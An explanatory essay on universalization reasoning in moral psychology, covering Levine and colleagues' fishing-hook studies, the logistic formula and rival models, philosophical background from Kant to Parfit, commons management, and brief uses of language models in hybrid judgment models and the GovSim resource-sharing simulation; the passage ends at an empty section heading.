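# Universalization reasoning with language models: moral judgment and shared resources

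## What does it mean to ask what would happen if everyone did that?

Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. People use it when they urge someone to vote, to pay a train fare or to leave the flowers in a public park alone, and moral philosophers have used versions of it since Immanuel Kant. Psychologists have turned the question into a formula that predicts some of the moral judgments people make. More recently, researchers have combined universalization with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, some to predict human judgments and others to stop simulated groups from using up a shared stock of fish or grass.

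### The fisher with the better hook

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) includes a fishing story that shows why the question is puzzling. A more powerful hook comes on the market. If one fisher uses it, he catches more and nobody else catches less, but if many fishers use it, the fish die out. Suppose that the others would also like to use the hook but have decided not to, and that he knows they will stick to that decision. His using it harms nobody and breaks no rule. Yet 56% of the people who read a story of this kind did not find using the hook acceptable.

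In another study in the same paper, 130 people read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and said which of four reasons convincingly explained why each act was wrong. For stories like the one about overfishing, 77% of responses accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad". Only 32% accepted that the act was unfair, 20% that it harmed someone, and 9% that the person could have helped more people. Because the participants chose from a list, they may have recognized a reason that they would never have thought of themselves. They also accepted the "if everyone did that" reason fairly readily in stories of plain harm, such as hitting a person, where 52% of responses included it. Still, in stories like the overfishing one, they accepted it far more often than any other reason.

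### Threshold, aggregation and coordination problems

Levine and colleagues call the hook case a threshold problem, in which an act harms nobody when few people do it and harms everyone when many do. They describe such cases with a utility function, U(n), which measures how well the whole group fares when n people do the act. U(n) holds steady or rises a little at first, falls over a middle range of n called the harm threshold, and then stays low.

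Armed robbery, by contrast, is an aggregation problem. Each robbery makes things worse by roughly the same amount, so U(n) falls from the first one. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination problem. Things go best if everybody drives on the same side, whichever it is, and a lone driver on the other side endangers others.

This difference matters for testing whether people universalize. A single robber or wrong-way driver makes things worse, so U(1) is lower than U(0), and an observer who counts only actual consequences will condemn them without imagining everyone doing the same. For the driver, universalizing would even give the wrong answer, because there would be no problem if everyone drove on the left. With the hook, U(1) is at least as high as U(0), so actual consequences give no reason to object. If people object anyway, they must be reasoning in some other way.

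The line between these types is less clear than the definitions suggest. Levine and colleagues use littering as an example of aggregation, in which each piece of litter adds a little harm. The philosopher Aaron Salomon, in *What If Everyone Did That?* (2025), instead describes littering as a case where one piece of trash makes no difference to how pleasant a neighborhood is, though a great deal of trash does. Both descriptions are reasonable, depending on whether one measures the amount of litter or the pleasantness of the neighborhood.

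The definition includes the words "felt free to" because people who are free to do something may not want to do it. Everyone is already free to become a dentist, for example, but hardly anyone wants to. If the test were what would happen if everyone actually became one, being a dentist would be wrong, since a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. *What if everybody did that?*, an abstract by the same team (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues), defined universalization by the outcome if all people "similarly situated" to the actor acted as he does. The 2020 paper defines it instead by what would follow if everyone had the same moral permission, so that only the people who want to do the act would do it.

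### What the philosophers asked

Philosophers have asked several different questions under nearly the same name. The oldest famous one comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which tells us to act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that we could at the same time will to become a universal law. Kant's example is a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to pay it back, though he knows he never will. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man could no longer get money by making one, so his maxim would defeat itself as a universal law. Other maxims, such as never helping anyone, fail for a different reason. Kant thinks a world in which nobody helped anybody could exist, but no one could consistently will it, because each of us will sometimes need help.

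Kant does not condemn the act for its bad results in either case. In an older translation of the same book, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he says explicitly that we must reject the lying promise because it could not be a universal law, not because of any disadvantage to ourselves or others. A Kantian could still object to the hook on the grounds that the fisher's plan would undermine itself, whatever happened to the rest of the village. He wants the hook to catch extra fish, but if everyone used it there would be no fish to catch.

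Marcus Singer, an American philosopher, wrote down the everyday version of this reasoning in 1955. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, a paper on how moral theories that judge by consequences can deal with such cases, quotes his "generalization argument": if everyone were to do that, the consequences would be disastrous (or undesirable), and therefore no one ought to do it. The argument depends entirely on these imagined consequences. Singer left much open, including who counts as "everyone" and how bad the results have to be.

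R. M. Hare's similar-sounding principle of "universalizability", from the same years, is a demand for consistency. If I call an act right for me, I must call it right for anyone else whose situation is similar in the ways that matter. On its own, this does not rule out what the fisher does. He can consistently say that anyone who is the only person with the hook may use it. Hare later made a stronger claim, writing in 1981 that the requirement to universalize our prescriptions "generates utilitarianism", the view that we should do what produces the most well-being overall. Critics such as J. L. Mackie denied that an analysis of moral words could establish utilitarianism. In *Reasoning towards utilitarianism* (1990), Peter Singer (a different Singer) accepted Mackie's point about words but thought that Hare could reach the same conclusion with the help of some of Mackie's own arguments.

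Levine and colleagues cite Hare as a forerunner and link his work to rule utilitarianism, a form of rule consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, rule consequentialists select rules by how good their consequences are, and judge an act wrong if the selected rules forbid it. For the fishery, they would ask whether a code that permits the hook would do more good than one that bans it.

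This answers one of the questions Singer left open, but it has the same problem with "everyone." Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the approach, evaluates a code by supposing that 90% of people have internalized it. If he supposed 100%, there would be nobody to deter, and the best code would not need rules about punishing offenders. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* reports that even supporters of the theory find the 90% figure arbitrary. The psychologists' version avoids choosing a percentage by counting the interested parties, the people who would do the act if they felt morally free to. Despite its name, their universalization is closer to Marcus Singer's generalization argument than to Hare's universalizability.

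### Why an imaginary outcome should count

None of this explains why a fisher should care about something that will not happen. In *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?* (1953), Ewing asked how the results of everybody's lying can be a reason against my lying, when my lie will not make everybody lie. Still, he thought that almost everyone appeals to such results in some cases, for example when a man says he should not have to pay income tax because he would miss the money and the state would not.

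Ewing's answer depends on how many people the excuse would cover. "The state won't notice my share" is true of nearly every taxpayer. If it excused one of them, it would excuse them all and there would be no taxes, so it cannot be a good excuse. A man who asks to pay less because he has ten children to support is different, since few people could say the same and the state can afford to let them pay less. The same reasoning fits the dentist, and it explains why the number of people who want the new hook should affect whether one fisher may use it.

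But the argument has a gap. The fisher's excuse is that nobody else is using the hook, which stops being true once enough others act on it, so the excuse could never apply to the whole village at once. Ewing himself saw that accepting his argument creates a problem for utilitarians, because they also believe that whether an act is right depends on what that particular act brings about.

Salomon fills the gap by appealing to fairness. He argues that asking "what if everyone did that?" is a way of telling someone that they are making an exception of themselves by enjoying what others maintain through restraint without showing restraint themselves. On this view, the imagined disaster only serves to show the unfairness. I find this the most plausible defense of the question, but it fits the survey answers imperfectly.

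When Levine and colleagues asked another group why using the hook was wrong, 86% accepted the reason based on what would happen if everyone did it, and 56% accepted that it was unfair. Many people seem to find the bad outcome reason enough by itself.

### Shared fish and shared grass

Fisheries appear often in this work because a fish stock is a common-pool resource, meaning that many people can draw on it and whatever one person takes is gone for the others. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why people overuse such stocks. Nobody owns the fish in an open sea, so a fisher who leaves one in the water has no assurance that it will be there tomorrow. Boats keep joining as long as fishing is profitable. Eventually the average boat only just covers its costs, and the profit that a smaller fleet could have made is gone.

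The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). His example is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the gain from it but bears only a small part of the harm from overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, as does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined.

Real communities often manage shared resources well. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had kept shared land and water in use for centuries. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated through them. Ostrom also found failures. The successful communities tended to have rules that the users had helped make, and some way of watching each other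 and penalizing cheats.

Once such rules exist, people hardly need to universalize. In MIT News' *How we make moral decisions*, Sydney Levine says we do not rely on passengers to work out what would happen if nobody paid for the bus, because the law already requires them to pay. Universalizing is more useful where no rule exists yet. The hook in her colleagues' example is a new technology, and the article adds the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, before many local governments required masks.

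The fisher in the hook story faces a yes-or-no choice, while people who share a lake must repeatedly decide how much to take. Suppose that five boats share a lake that can lose 50 tons of fish this month and be as full as before next month. The sustainable limit is 50 tons, and the per-person limit is an equal share of that, 10 tons. A skipper wonders whether he may take 12. If everyone did that, the catch would be 60 tons and the stock would shrink, whereas it would not shrink if everyone took 9. However sincerely he asks the moral question, he can't answer it without knowing the sustainable limit and the number of boats. Past the limit, each extra ton also leaves fewer fish for next month, so overfishing looks more like an aggregation problem than the hook did.

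### Two ways of bringing in a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model. A language-model agent is a language model with a role, a memory and choices to make in a simulation, for instance as one of several fishers on a lake. Between choices, the agent receives information about what has happened and may exchange messages with the other agents.

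Researchers have combined universalization with language models in two quite different ways. One is a hybrid model, in which the language model reads a story and estimates the inputs to the psychologists' formula, such as how badly things would go if all the interested parties acted. The formula then gives the moral judgment. The language model supplies knowledge about the world, while the moral principle stays in the formula, where a reader can inspect it.

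The other design puts universalization into the prompt. In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), five agents share a renewable resource, and experimenters can add a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Each agent then decides how much to take, without a formula to determine the answer, and the experimenters check whether the resource survives.

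The designs differ in who works out the collective consequence. Levine and colleagues told their human participants, as part of the story, how many hooks would wipe out the fish. In a hybrid model, the language model estimates the consequence, at least where the story gives no figures, so a wrong judgment may come from a poor estimate and be little evidence against the principle. In GovSim, the experimenters' software calculates the safe catch and adds it to the prompt. An agent that then takes less may have done so because it considered everyone acting alike, or only because it learned the safe catch.

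People, too, sometimes fail to universalize, for example about climate change. Levine suggests in MIT News that one reason may be that they know too little about the harm certain actions can do. A skipper who has never heard of the 50-ton limit is in that position, and so is an agent that has to calculate the limit from the rules of its simulation.

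## How is the question turned into a formula?

### Counting the people who would do it

A formula for "what if everyone did that?" has to specify how many people count as "everyone." Counting every person would make it wrong to become a dentist. In his lectures on Kant, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) gives the more serious example of someone who decides not to have children in order to do more for future generations. If everyone did the same, there would be no future generations to help, but Parfit thinks it is clearly mistaken to condemn the choice for that reason.

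Parfit distinguishes two tests in Kant. Under what he calls the Law of Nature Formula, an act is wrong unless we could rationally will that everyone does it. He links this test to the question "What if everyone did that?" Under the Moral Belief Formula, an act is wrong unless we could rationally will that everyone believes it permissible, which he links to "What if everyone thought like you?" The two tests can give different results because people don't do everything they think is permissible. For example, many people who see nothing wrong with having no children still have them.

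Levine and colleagues ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, a version of the question that builds on the second test. Their formula replaces "everyone" with the number of interested parties, n_i. Few people want to become dentists, so n_i is small and society would survive if everyone felt free to become one.

The interested parties include people who would like to act but choose not to. Suppose 20 people fish in a lake and one of them, John, is thinking of using the new hook. If the other 19 would like to use it too but have decided against it because they worry about the fish, all 19 count. If they enjoy fishing at a leisurely pace and have no use for a bigger catch, none of them count.

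Parfit's tests still depend on what a person could rationally will. Levine and colleagues instead compare how well the group would fare, which they can express in numbers.

### The equation

The comparison is between two imaginary worlds. In one, everyone feels morally bound not to use the hook, so nobody uses it and the group's welfare is U(0). In the other, everyone feels free to use it, all the interested parties do, and the group's welfare is U(n_i). The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then:

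P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n_i)) + β))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The difference U(0) − U(n_i) is what the group would lose if everyone felt free to act. The probability approaches 0 when the loss is large and 1 when there is a large gain instead. The resulting S-shaped curve is the logistic function, a common way to model how differences in value affect choices.

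The symbol τ (tau) sets how strongly the loss affects the judgment. If τ is 0, the outcome makes no difference, while if τ is very large, even a small loss makes people almost certain to condemn the act. Levine and colleagues call τ the "temperature", which can confuse readers because a higher τ means less randomness, while a higher temperature in some other formulas means more. For example, *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) simulates people leaving a queue, and its temperature divides instead of multiplying, so a higher value makes behavior more random. The size of τ also depends on the units of U. If someone doubles all the welfare numbers, halving τ gives the same predictions.

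The symbol β (beta) is a bias against calling things acceptable when it is positive, and toward it when negative. It matters most when the two worlds are about equally good. If they are exactly equal, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(β)), which is 0.5 when β is 0, 0.27 when β is 1 and 0.73 when β is −1.

The result is a prediction of what people will say about the act. A value of 0.73 could mean that 73 out of 100 people would always accept the hook, or that each person would accept it 73% of the time, and the equation doesn't distinguish between the two.

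### Four other ways of judging

Levine and colleagues also write down four rival models. In the outcome-based model, a person considers what John's own act would change. If n_a is the number of people actually using the hook now, the probability is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(n_a) − U(n_a + 1)) + β))

This depends on the utility function and on how many people actually use the hook. The number who would like to use it makes no difference.

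The pessimistic outcome model is for someone who expects all the interested parties to give in and use the hook eventually. It puts n_i in place of n_a:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(n_i) − U(n_i + 1)) + β))

Like universalization, this model is sensitive to both the number of interested parties and the harm threshold. But it treats John's use of the hook as wrong only where his hook might be the one that makes the fish population collapse. Beyond that point, the population will collapse with or without his hook, so using it does no further harm.

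In the simpler rule-based model, the probability is p if no rule forbids the act and 1 − p if a rule does, where p measures how much rules influence the judgment. The formula doesn't include the fish or the other fishers' wishes.

In the norm-based model, people go by how many others think the act wrong. If n_p of the n people in the group think so, the published equation is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(n_p/n) + θ))

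Levine and colleagues describe θ (theta) as the share of people, between 0 and 1, at which the judgment changes. But in the printed equation, if τ and θ are both positive, the probability stays below 0.5 even when nobody objects to the act. An exponent of τ(n_p/n − θ) would fit the description, so the printed version is probably a mistake. Neither version contains U, so the prediction is the same whether or not the hook can wipe out the fish.

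The norm-based model can still make predictions similar to universalization's in some stories. If 19 people want to use the hook but refuse to, an observer may infer that they think using it is wrong, and n_p then rises along with n_i. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to change the harm threshold while keeping the number of interested parties fixed.

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews research on morality as a kind of agreement and concludes that models based on rules, outcomes or norms cannot account for all the patterns in the human data. It also covers virtual bargaining, a competing model missing from the list of four, in which people work out what everyone concerned would agree to if they could negotiate. Twenty fishers might well agree to ban the hook if all of them wanted to use it, but to let John use it if he were the only one who did. Levine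 and colleagues suggest that people who universalize may be simulating such a bargain, but say their study cannot determine whether they are.

### A worked example

The following example shows where the models disagree, using made-up values that keep the arithmetic easy. Let U(n) be 0 when fewer than seven people use the hook and −1 when seven or more do. Let τ be 3 and β be −1, and suppose nobody uses the hook yet, so n_a is 0.

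If two people are interested, U(0) and U(2) are both 0. The exponent is 3 × 0 − 1 = −1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. If 19 are interested, U(19) is −1. The exponent is 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 7.39), or 0.12.

The outcome-based model gives 0.73 in both cases, because it compares U(0) with U(1), which are equal. The pessimistic model gives 0.12 when six are interested, because a seventh user would destroy the fishery. It gives 0.73 when 19 are interested, because U(19) and U(20) are equally bad.

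| Interested parties | Universalization | Outcome-based | Pessimistic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 19 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Whether John counts as an interested party matters only near the threshold, where it changes the row for six. By definition he should count, since he wants to use the hook. But Levine and colleagues count only the others in their stories, so n_i is 0 when only John is interested. If John is counted along with six others, there are seven interested parties, and universalization should also give 0.12.

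The low value for 19 also depends on τ. If τ were 1.5 instead of 3, universalization would give 0.38, a much milder judgment of the same collapse.

The equation also works without a threshold. Suppose each hook lowers the group's utility by 0.05, so that U(19) is −0.95. If 19 people are interested, the universalization model gives 0.14, while the outcome-based model gives 0.70, only slightly less than it gives for a harmless act. Parfit thinks Kant's test does much better than most other principles in cases like this, such as overfishing and overgrazing, where many people share the harm and each act's effect on any one of them is trivial or imperceptible.

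He also says the test works best when each act has roughly the same effect however many people act. The hook doesn't meet that condition, since the first person to use it does no harm and the seventh ruins the lake. Levine and colleagues chose threshold problems because the rival models' predictions differ most clearly there.

The equation is also limited because it compares only two worlds, one where nobody uses the hook and one where all the interested parties do. If the lake can support six hooks, the best arrangement might be for people to take turns, six at a time, much as the fishers at Alanya rotate their fishing spots. The formula would rate John's use of the hook as unacceptable, but it can't be used to find this alternative.

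### What the formula needs from outside

Most of the work in using the formula is describing the act, counting the interested parties, estimating the utility function and deciding whose welfare it measures. After that, the calculation is trivial. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), a paper on how people judge exceptions to rules, argues that universalizing probably involves slow, deliberate thought because it takes so much effort and information.

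The number of interested parties is hard to observe because it includes people who are not acting. In the 2020 stories, John learns it by speaking to each of the others, but a skipper in a busy port would have to guess. The formula also uses a single fixed number, although the real number might change as people start using the hook, since some might stop when they see the catch falling.

The utility function is harder still. Kwon and colleagues point out that the 2020 stories supplied it, which leaves open whether people can work out such consequences for themselves. They therefore studied a case where the consequences aren't given. Eight characters in a computer game stand in line to collect water, and one leaves the line and heads straight for the water.

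To calculate what would happen if everyone felt free to leave the line, the researchers assumed that each character would try to get water as quickly as possible. At every step, each character plans the shortest path to its goal, treating the others as stationary obstacles. The characters then move one after another in their original order. The researchers ran this simulation five times for each map and averaged the results. On some maps everyone can leave the line without trouble, while on others the characters get in each other's way and everyone is slower.

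Someone still has to choose how to measure the outcome in the imagined world. Kwon and colleagues calculated the total time saved or lost, the delays to those who finished later than they would have in line, and the gap between the first and last to finish. They note that people might also judge the imagined world by whether each individual could accept it. Researchers later asked the language model GPT-4 to estimate some of the formula's inputs.

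The choice of whose welfare to count can reverse the verdict. Levine and colleagues count everyone who uses the lake, which fits their participants' judgments better than counting only John. In his objection to Kant's own test, Parfit imagines a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away Black guests. The owner can will that every hotel owner does the same, because he knows that nobody will turn him away. A utility function that covered only hotel owners would also permit him to turn Black guests away.

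Including the guests brings their losses into the calculation, but that may not be enough. If U is a simple total, small gains to many people can outweigh a severe loss to a few, which is also a problem for other theories that add up welfare.

### Which rule to universalize

The hardest part is choosing how to describe the act. Levine and colleagues ask which rule we should universalize if John uses the hook on July 17. It could be "anyone may use the hook", "anyone named John may use the hook" or "anyone may use the hook on July 17". With the numbers from the worked example, the first rule gives 0.12 if 19 people are interested, and the second gives 0.73 if there is only one John at the lake. The third rule changes the utility function instead, because using the hook for one day might do little harm to the fish.

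Kant's test has the same weakness. The blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) discusses an example from Parfit's later work, in which a thief steals a wallet from a woman who is wearing white, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could will that everyone act in exactly this way, since hardly anyone else will ever have the chance. *Universalizing as a moral demand* (2014) makes the same point with a man called Paul who lies in Lisbon on May 27th. Truth-telling would survive if everyone followed a rule that specific.

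A description can also be too broad. In his 2002 lectures, Parfit imagines an egoist whose only policy is "Do whatever would be best for me." The egoist could not rationally want everyone else to live by this policy, so everything he does fails Kant's test, even saving a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Similarly, John's policy might be to catch as many fish as he can. If everyone adopted it, they might empty the lake, and by Kant's test it would then be wrong for John even to get up an hour early to fish.

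Parfit proposes ignoring the policy and considering what the person is intentionally doing, including the morally relevant effects that he intends or foresees. This excludes details such as the strawberries and John's name. But it requires knowing which features are morally relevant, which the formula does not specify. The phrase "similarly situated" in the earlier abstract by Levine and colleagues has the same problem, since someone must decide which similarities count. The 2020 paper compares the problem to inferring a general pattern from a single example and leaves it unsolved.

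John knows that nobody else will use the hook, which is why his using it does no harm. This fact is much harder to dismiss than his name. If he proposed the rule "anyone may use the hook while nobody else is using it" and everyone felt free to follow it, there would never be more than one hook in the lake. The number to put into the utility function would be 1, and universalization would give 0.73, the same as the outcome-based model. It gives 0.12 only if the rule leaves out the fact that nobody else will use the hook, which is surely the first thing John would mention in his defense.

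*Kantian Free Riding*, a paper on how Kantians can tell unfair free riding from innocent coordination, suggests a reply. It argues that free riders refuse to do their part regardless of what other people prefer. John's rule depends on what the others do but ignores what they want. If 19 other people would also like to be the one with the hook, he has given himself a privilege over them. This is a good reason for the formula to count the people who want to act.

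Still, the two approaches can disagree. According to *Kantian Free Riding*, the fault is not caring whether others share one's preferences. Suppose John would have used the hook whatever the others wanted, and none of them happens to want it. He seems to have the free rider's attitude, yet the formula gives his act 0.73, the same as if he had asked everyone first.

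## Do people judge in the way the formula says?

The formula predicts that people's verdict on John's hook will depend on how many others would like to use it and on whether the fish would survive if they all did. Levine and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies and found the expected pattern each time, including among children as young as four. But the pattern seems to come from only a minority of the participants.

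### From reasons to judgments

In the Study 1 survey, 77% of responses accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a reason against acts like overfishing. In stories about harm, 90% accepted harm to someone as a reason, and in stories about unfairness, such as not sharing, 87% accepted unfairness as a reason. Only 29% accepted the "if everyone did that" reason in the unfairness stories. A repeat of the survey gave similar results.

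Accepting a reason from a list doesn't show that someone used it, so in the later studies Levine and colleagues changed the facts of a story and checked whether people's verdicts changed too.

### Changing what the others want

In Study 2a, 20 vacationers fish in a lake near a small town. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use the new hook, but if more than seven do, the fish population is certain to collapse by the end of the summer. John asks each of the other 19 about the hook. In one version, none of them is interested in using it. In the other, all of them would like to use it but have decided not to for the sake of the fish. Each participant read only one version.

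When nobody else was interested, 76% found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% when everybody was. These figures also include four similar stories, about gathering mushrooms, gathering clams, hunting birds and trapping rabbits. John's hook has the same effect in both versions and no rule forbids it in either, so people who judged only by outcomes or existing rules had no reason to treat the versions differently.

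Participants might have been following the crowd, though, as the norm-based model assumes. Study 2b therefore kept the others' attitudes fixed and varied whether widespread use of the hook would harm the fish. In both versions, all the vacationers would like the hook but are personally committed to traditional fishing. In one, the fish die out if more than five people use the hook, while in the other, any number of people can use it without harm. In the first case, 51% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 93% in the second.

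The vacationers in this story don't know about the threshold, so they can't be holding back because of it. Participants who simply adopted the vacationers' attitude would have judged the two lakes alike. Levine and colleagues found the same difference when the vacationers knew about the threshold, and when the vacationers said only that using the hook was wrong.

Neither study would be convincing alone. In Study 2b, a participant who suspected that even one hook might damage the fragile lake would object to using it there but not at the sturdier lake, without imagining what everyone might do. But that suspicion can't explain the results of Study 2a, where the lake is equally fragile in both versions and only the others' wishes change.

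Salomon's account of the question as a complaint about unfairness can explain both results. John benefits from the sacrifice of the other 19 vacationers when they all want the hook and go without it, but they sacrifice nothing if they have no use for it. And if the hooks can't hurt the fish, the others' restraint doesn't protect anything that John could exploit. A participant who disliked free riding, and never imagined 20 hooks in the water, could give all the answers that the formula predicts. The reasons that participants accepted are some evidence for universalization, but the verdicts are consistent with both explanations.

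### Whose welfare counts

If everyone used the hook, John would lose his fish along with everyone else. Participants might therefore have been asking whether his plan would backfire on him, as some followers of Kant would, rather than whether the group would suffer. In Study 3, Levine and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving John a tour boat. A new motor oil would increase both his profits and the fishermen's. But if too many boats use it, the oil kills the fish, which ruins the fishermen without affecting John's tours.

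Among people who read the tour-boat story, 71% found it acceptable for John to use the oil when the fishermen had no interest in it, and 42% did when they were all interested. The drop was similar in the original fishing story, with no statistically significant difference between the two (P = 0.59).

Answers from a separate group of participants confirmed that readers understood who would lose. If everyone used the oil, 86% thought the fishermen would be worse off, but only 12% thought John would be, and 90% thought he would be at least as likely to achieve his goal. Too few people expected John to suffer to explain the 29-point drop in approval.

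This is good evidence that participants counted other people's losses. It doesn't show whether they added up welfare or imagined a bargain, since people reasoning either way would object to ruining the fishermen.

### How many people universalize?

The difference between two groups is a rough estimate of the share of people who changed their verdict for the predicted reason. It is 32 percentage points in Study 2a. Levine and colleagues report a difference of about 35 points for Study 2b, although the percentages they give, 93 and 51, are 42 points apart.

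Study 4a examined individuals' judgments. Each participant judged John's act six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested in the hook, in random order. For some participants, up to 4 people could use the hook harmlessly and 7 would wipe out the fish. For the rest, up to 10 could use it harmlessly and 13 would wipe out the fish.

Of the participants, 55% found the act acceptable in all six cases, and 18% found it unacceptable in all six. The remaining 27% changed their answer between cases. In that group, approval fell most steeply where the number of interested people crossed the harm threshold, and when the threshold was higher, the drop came at a higher number.

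A statistical model of all the participants' answers predicted them better when it included the threshold's position as well as the number of interested people (P = 0.013). If people were only counting how many others refrained, moving the threshold should have had no effect. Participants also said whether some rule prohibited the hook, but these answers did not help to predict their moral judgments.

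Only about 95 of the 350 people in the analysis (27%) were in the group whose answers varied. The group's average follows the formula, but someone who answered at random would usually have ended up in it too. So 27% is probably closer to an upper limit on the share of people who visibly universalized in this study than to an exact figure. Some of those who always approved may universalize about other things.

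The 18% who always objected condemned John even when nobody else wanted a hook. Study 4b suggests that they may have been judging the actual effects of his hook. New participants rated how much better or worse off the fishermen would be, on a scale from −50 to 50, if 1, 3, 8, 9, 14 or 20 people used the hook. (These numbers include John, so each is one higher than in Study 4a.) On average, they expected a slight improvement below the threshold and a large loss above it, but 14.6% thought that even a single hook would make the group worse off. The two studies had different participants, so the similarity between the two percentages is only suggestive.

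### Measured and idealized utility

The same ratings allowed a stricter test of the formula. The idealized utility function for the lake is flat except for the drop at the threshold. The measured function also slopes down slightly on both sides of the drop, perhaps because people weren't sure exactly where the harm would begin.

Levine and colleagues fitted the formula to the judgments of the 27% whose answers varied, first with the idealized function and then with the average ratings. Each time, they estimated a single τ (the strength of the outcome's influence) and a single β (the general bias) for both threshold conditions, so any difference in the formula's predictions between the conditions had to come from the utility function.

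They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a measure of how poorly a model fits the data with a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better. The measured function scored 609 and the idealized one 621. Because both versions have the same two parameters, the difference of 12 comes entirely from how well they match the data. It means the judgments are about 400 times as probable under the measured function (e raised to half the difference, or e⁶).

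So people's judgments matched the damage that readers typically expected more closely than they matched the step in the researchers' idealized function. An even better test would use each judge's own expectations. The ratings here were averages from other people, so they couldn't show whether the judges who expected the worst collapse also condemned John most firmly.

### Several methods of judging

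Levine and colleagues think that people make moral judgments in several ways, including by considering rules and actual outcomes, and that universalization is not the dominant one. They never claimed that everyone universalizes, and they leave open whether universalizers are a stable type of person or whether the same people use different methods at different times.

Research on virtual bargaining, the competing model based on imagined agreements, suggests that some people switch between ways of judging. Le Pargneux describes experiments in which a stranger offers someone money to alter a neighbor's property without permission, for example by painting the neighbor's house blue. About a third of participants consistently followed the rule against interfering with other people's property. Another third consistently considered what the neighbor would accept, and the rest switched between the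 two depending on the stakes. If universalization works the same way, the share of people who universalize would change with the story.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If someone who always approves can be described as judging by outcomes or rules, and someone who always objects as fearing the damage from a single hook, almost any set of answers fits some method. To make the theory more precise, psychologists would have to predict in advance when people will universalize. Levine and colleagues call this the "strategy selection problem" and leave it for future research.

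### Children

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral development. He put appeals to universalization in the last stage, which he thought people did not reach without formal moral theory. But he assigned people to stages by how they explained their verdicts, and young children may follow a principle that they can't put into words. So in Study 5, Levine and colleagues looked only at children's verdicts, not at their explanations.

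The analysis included 191 children aged 4 to 11, recruited on Boston Common, a public park. In one story, some children walk home along a path made of rocks, and Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection. In one version, nobody else wants one. In the other, all the children have rock collections and would like one, but they leave the rocks alone so that the path stays intact. Jimmy is alone when he takes the rock, so nobody can copy him.

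Each child heard one story of each kind, in varying order. In their answers to the first story alone, children were more likely to say "okay" when nobody else was interested (P = 0.009). The data were about 5.6 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none, which is moderate evidence. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on age. They also gave the stories to 201 adults, whose answers followed the same pattern as in Study 2a.

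The effect is much weaker when each child's two answers are compared. Of the 180 children who answered both stories, 143 (79.4%) gave the same answer twice, 26 switched in the predicted direction, and 11 switched the other way. Chance would not easily produce a difference this large (P = 0.02), but the net shift is only 15 children, or 8%.

Some children may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, which would make the first story the fairer test. However, Levine and colleagues say they based the rest of the analysis on the first story because so few children had switched answers, so they seem to have chosen it after seeing the data. They also didn't test a version where taking many rocks does no harm, as they did for adults in Study 2b. A child who thought "the others all decided not to, so he shouldn't either" would have given the predicted answers. The study makes it plausible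 that young children universalize, though Levine and colleagues urge caution.

### Who was left out

The adult studies used paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the researchers excluded many of them for failing control questions.

| Study | Recruited | Excluded | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reasons) | 150 | 20 | 13% |
| 2a (others' interest) | 1,000 | 394 | 39% |
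| 2b (harm threshold) | 431 | 181 | 42% |
| 3 (tour boat, moral judgments) | 840 | 284 | 34% |
| 4a (six judgments each) | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| 4b (utility ratings) | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| 5 (children) | 219 | 28 | 13% |

These exclusions make sense because the test works only if participants believe that nobody else will use the hook. Someone who expects the other 19 to give in, or to copy John, may object because of what they think will actually happen. Levine and colleagues also preregistered their plans for Studies 2a, 2b, 4a and 4b.

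But excluding half the sample makes the percentages hard to generalize, so 27% is a poor estimate of how many people in general universalize. People who can keep all these conditions in mind may be unusually careful readers, who may universalize more or less often than others. The exclusions could also have made the groups less comparable. A story in which 19 people want a hook but won't use it is harder to believe than one in which 19 people don't want it. If more participants failed the questions about the harder story, those who remained would differ from the other group in more than the story they had read. These problems don't suggest that the effect is spurious, since it appeared with different stories and thresholds.

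### Jumping the queue

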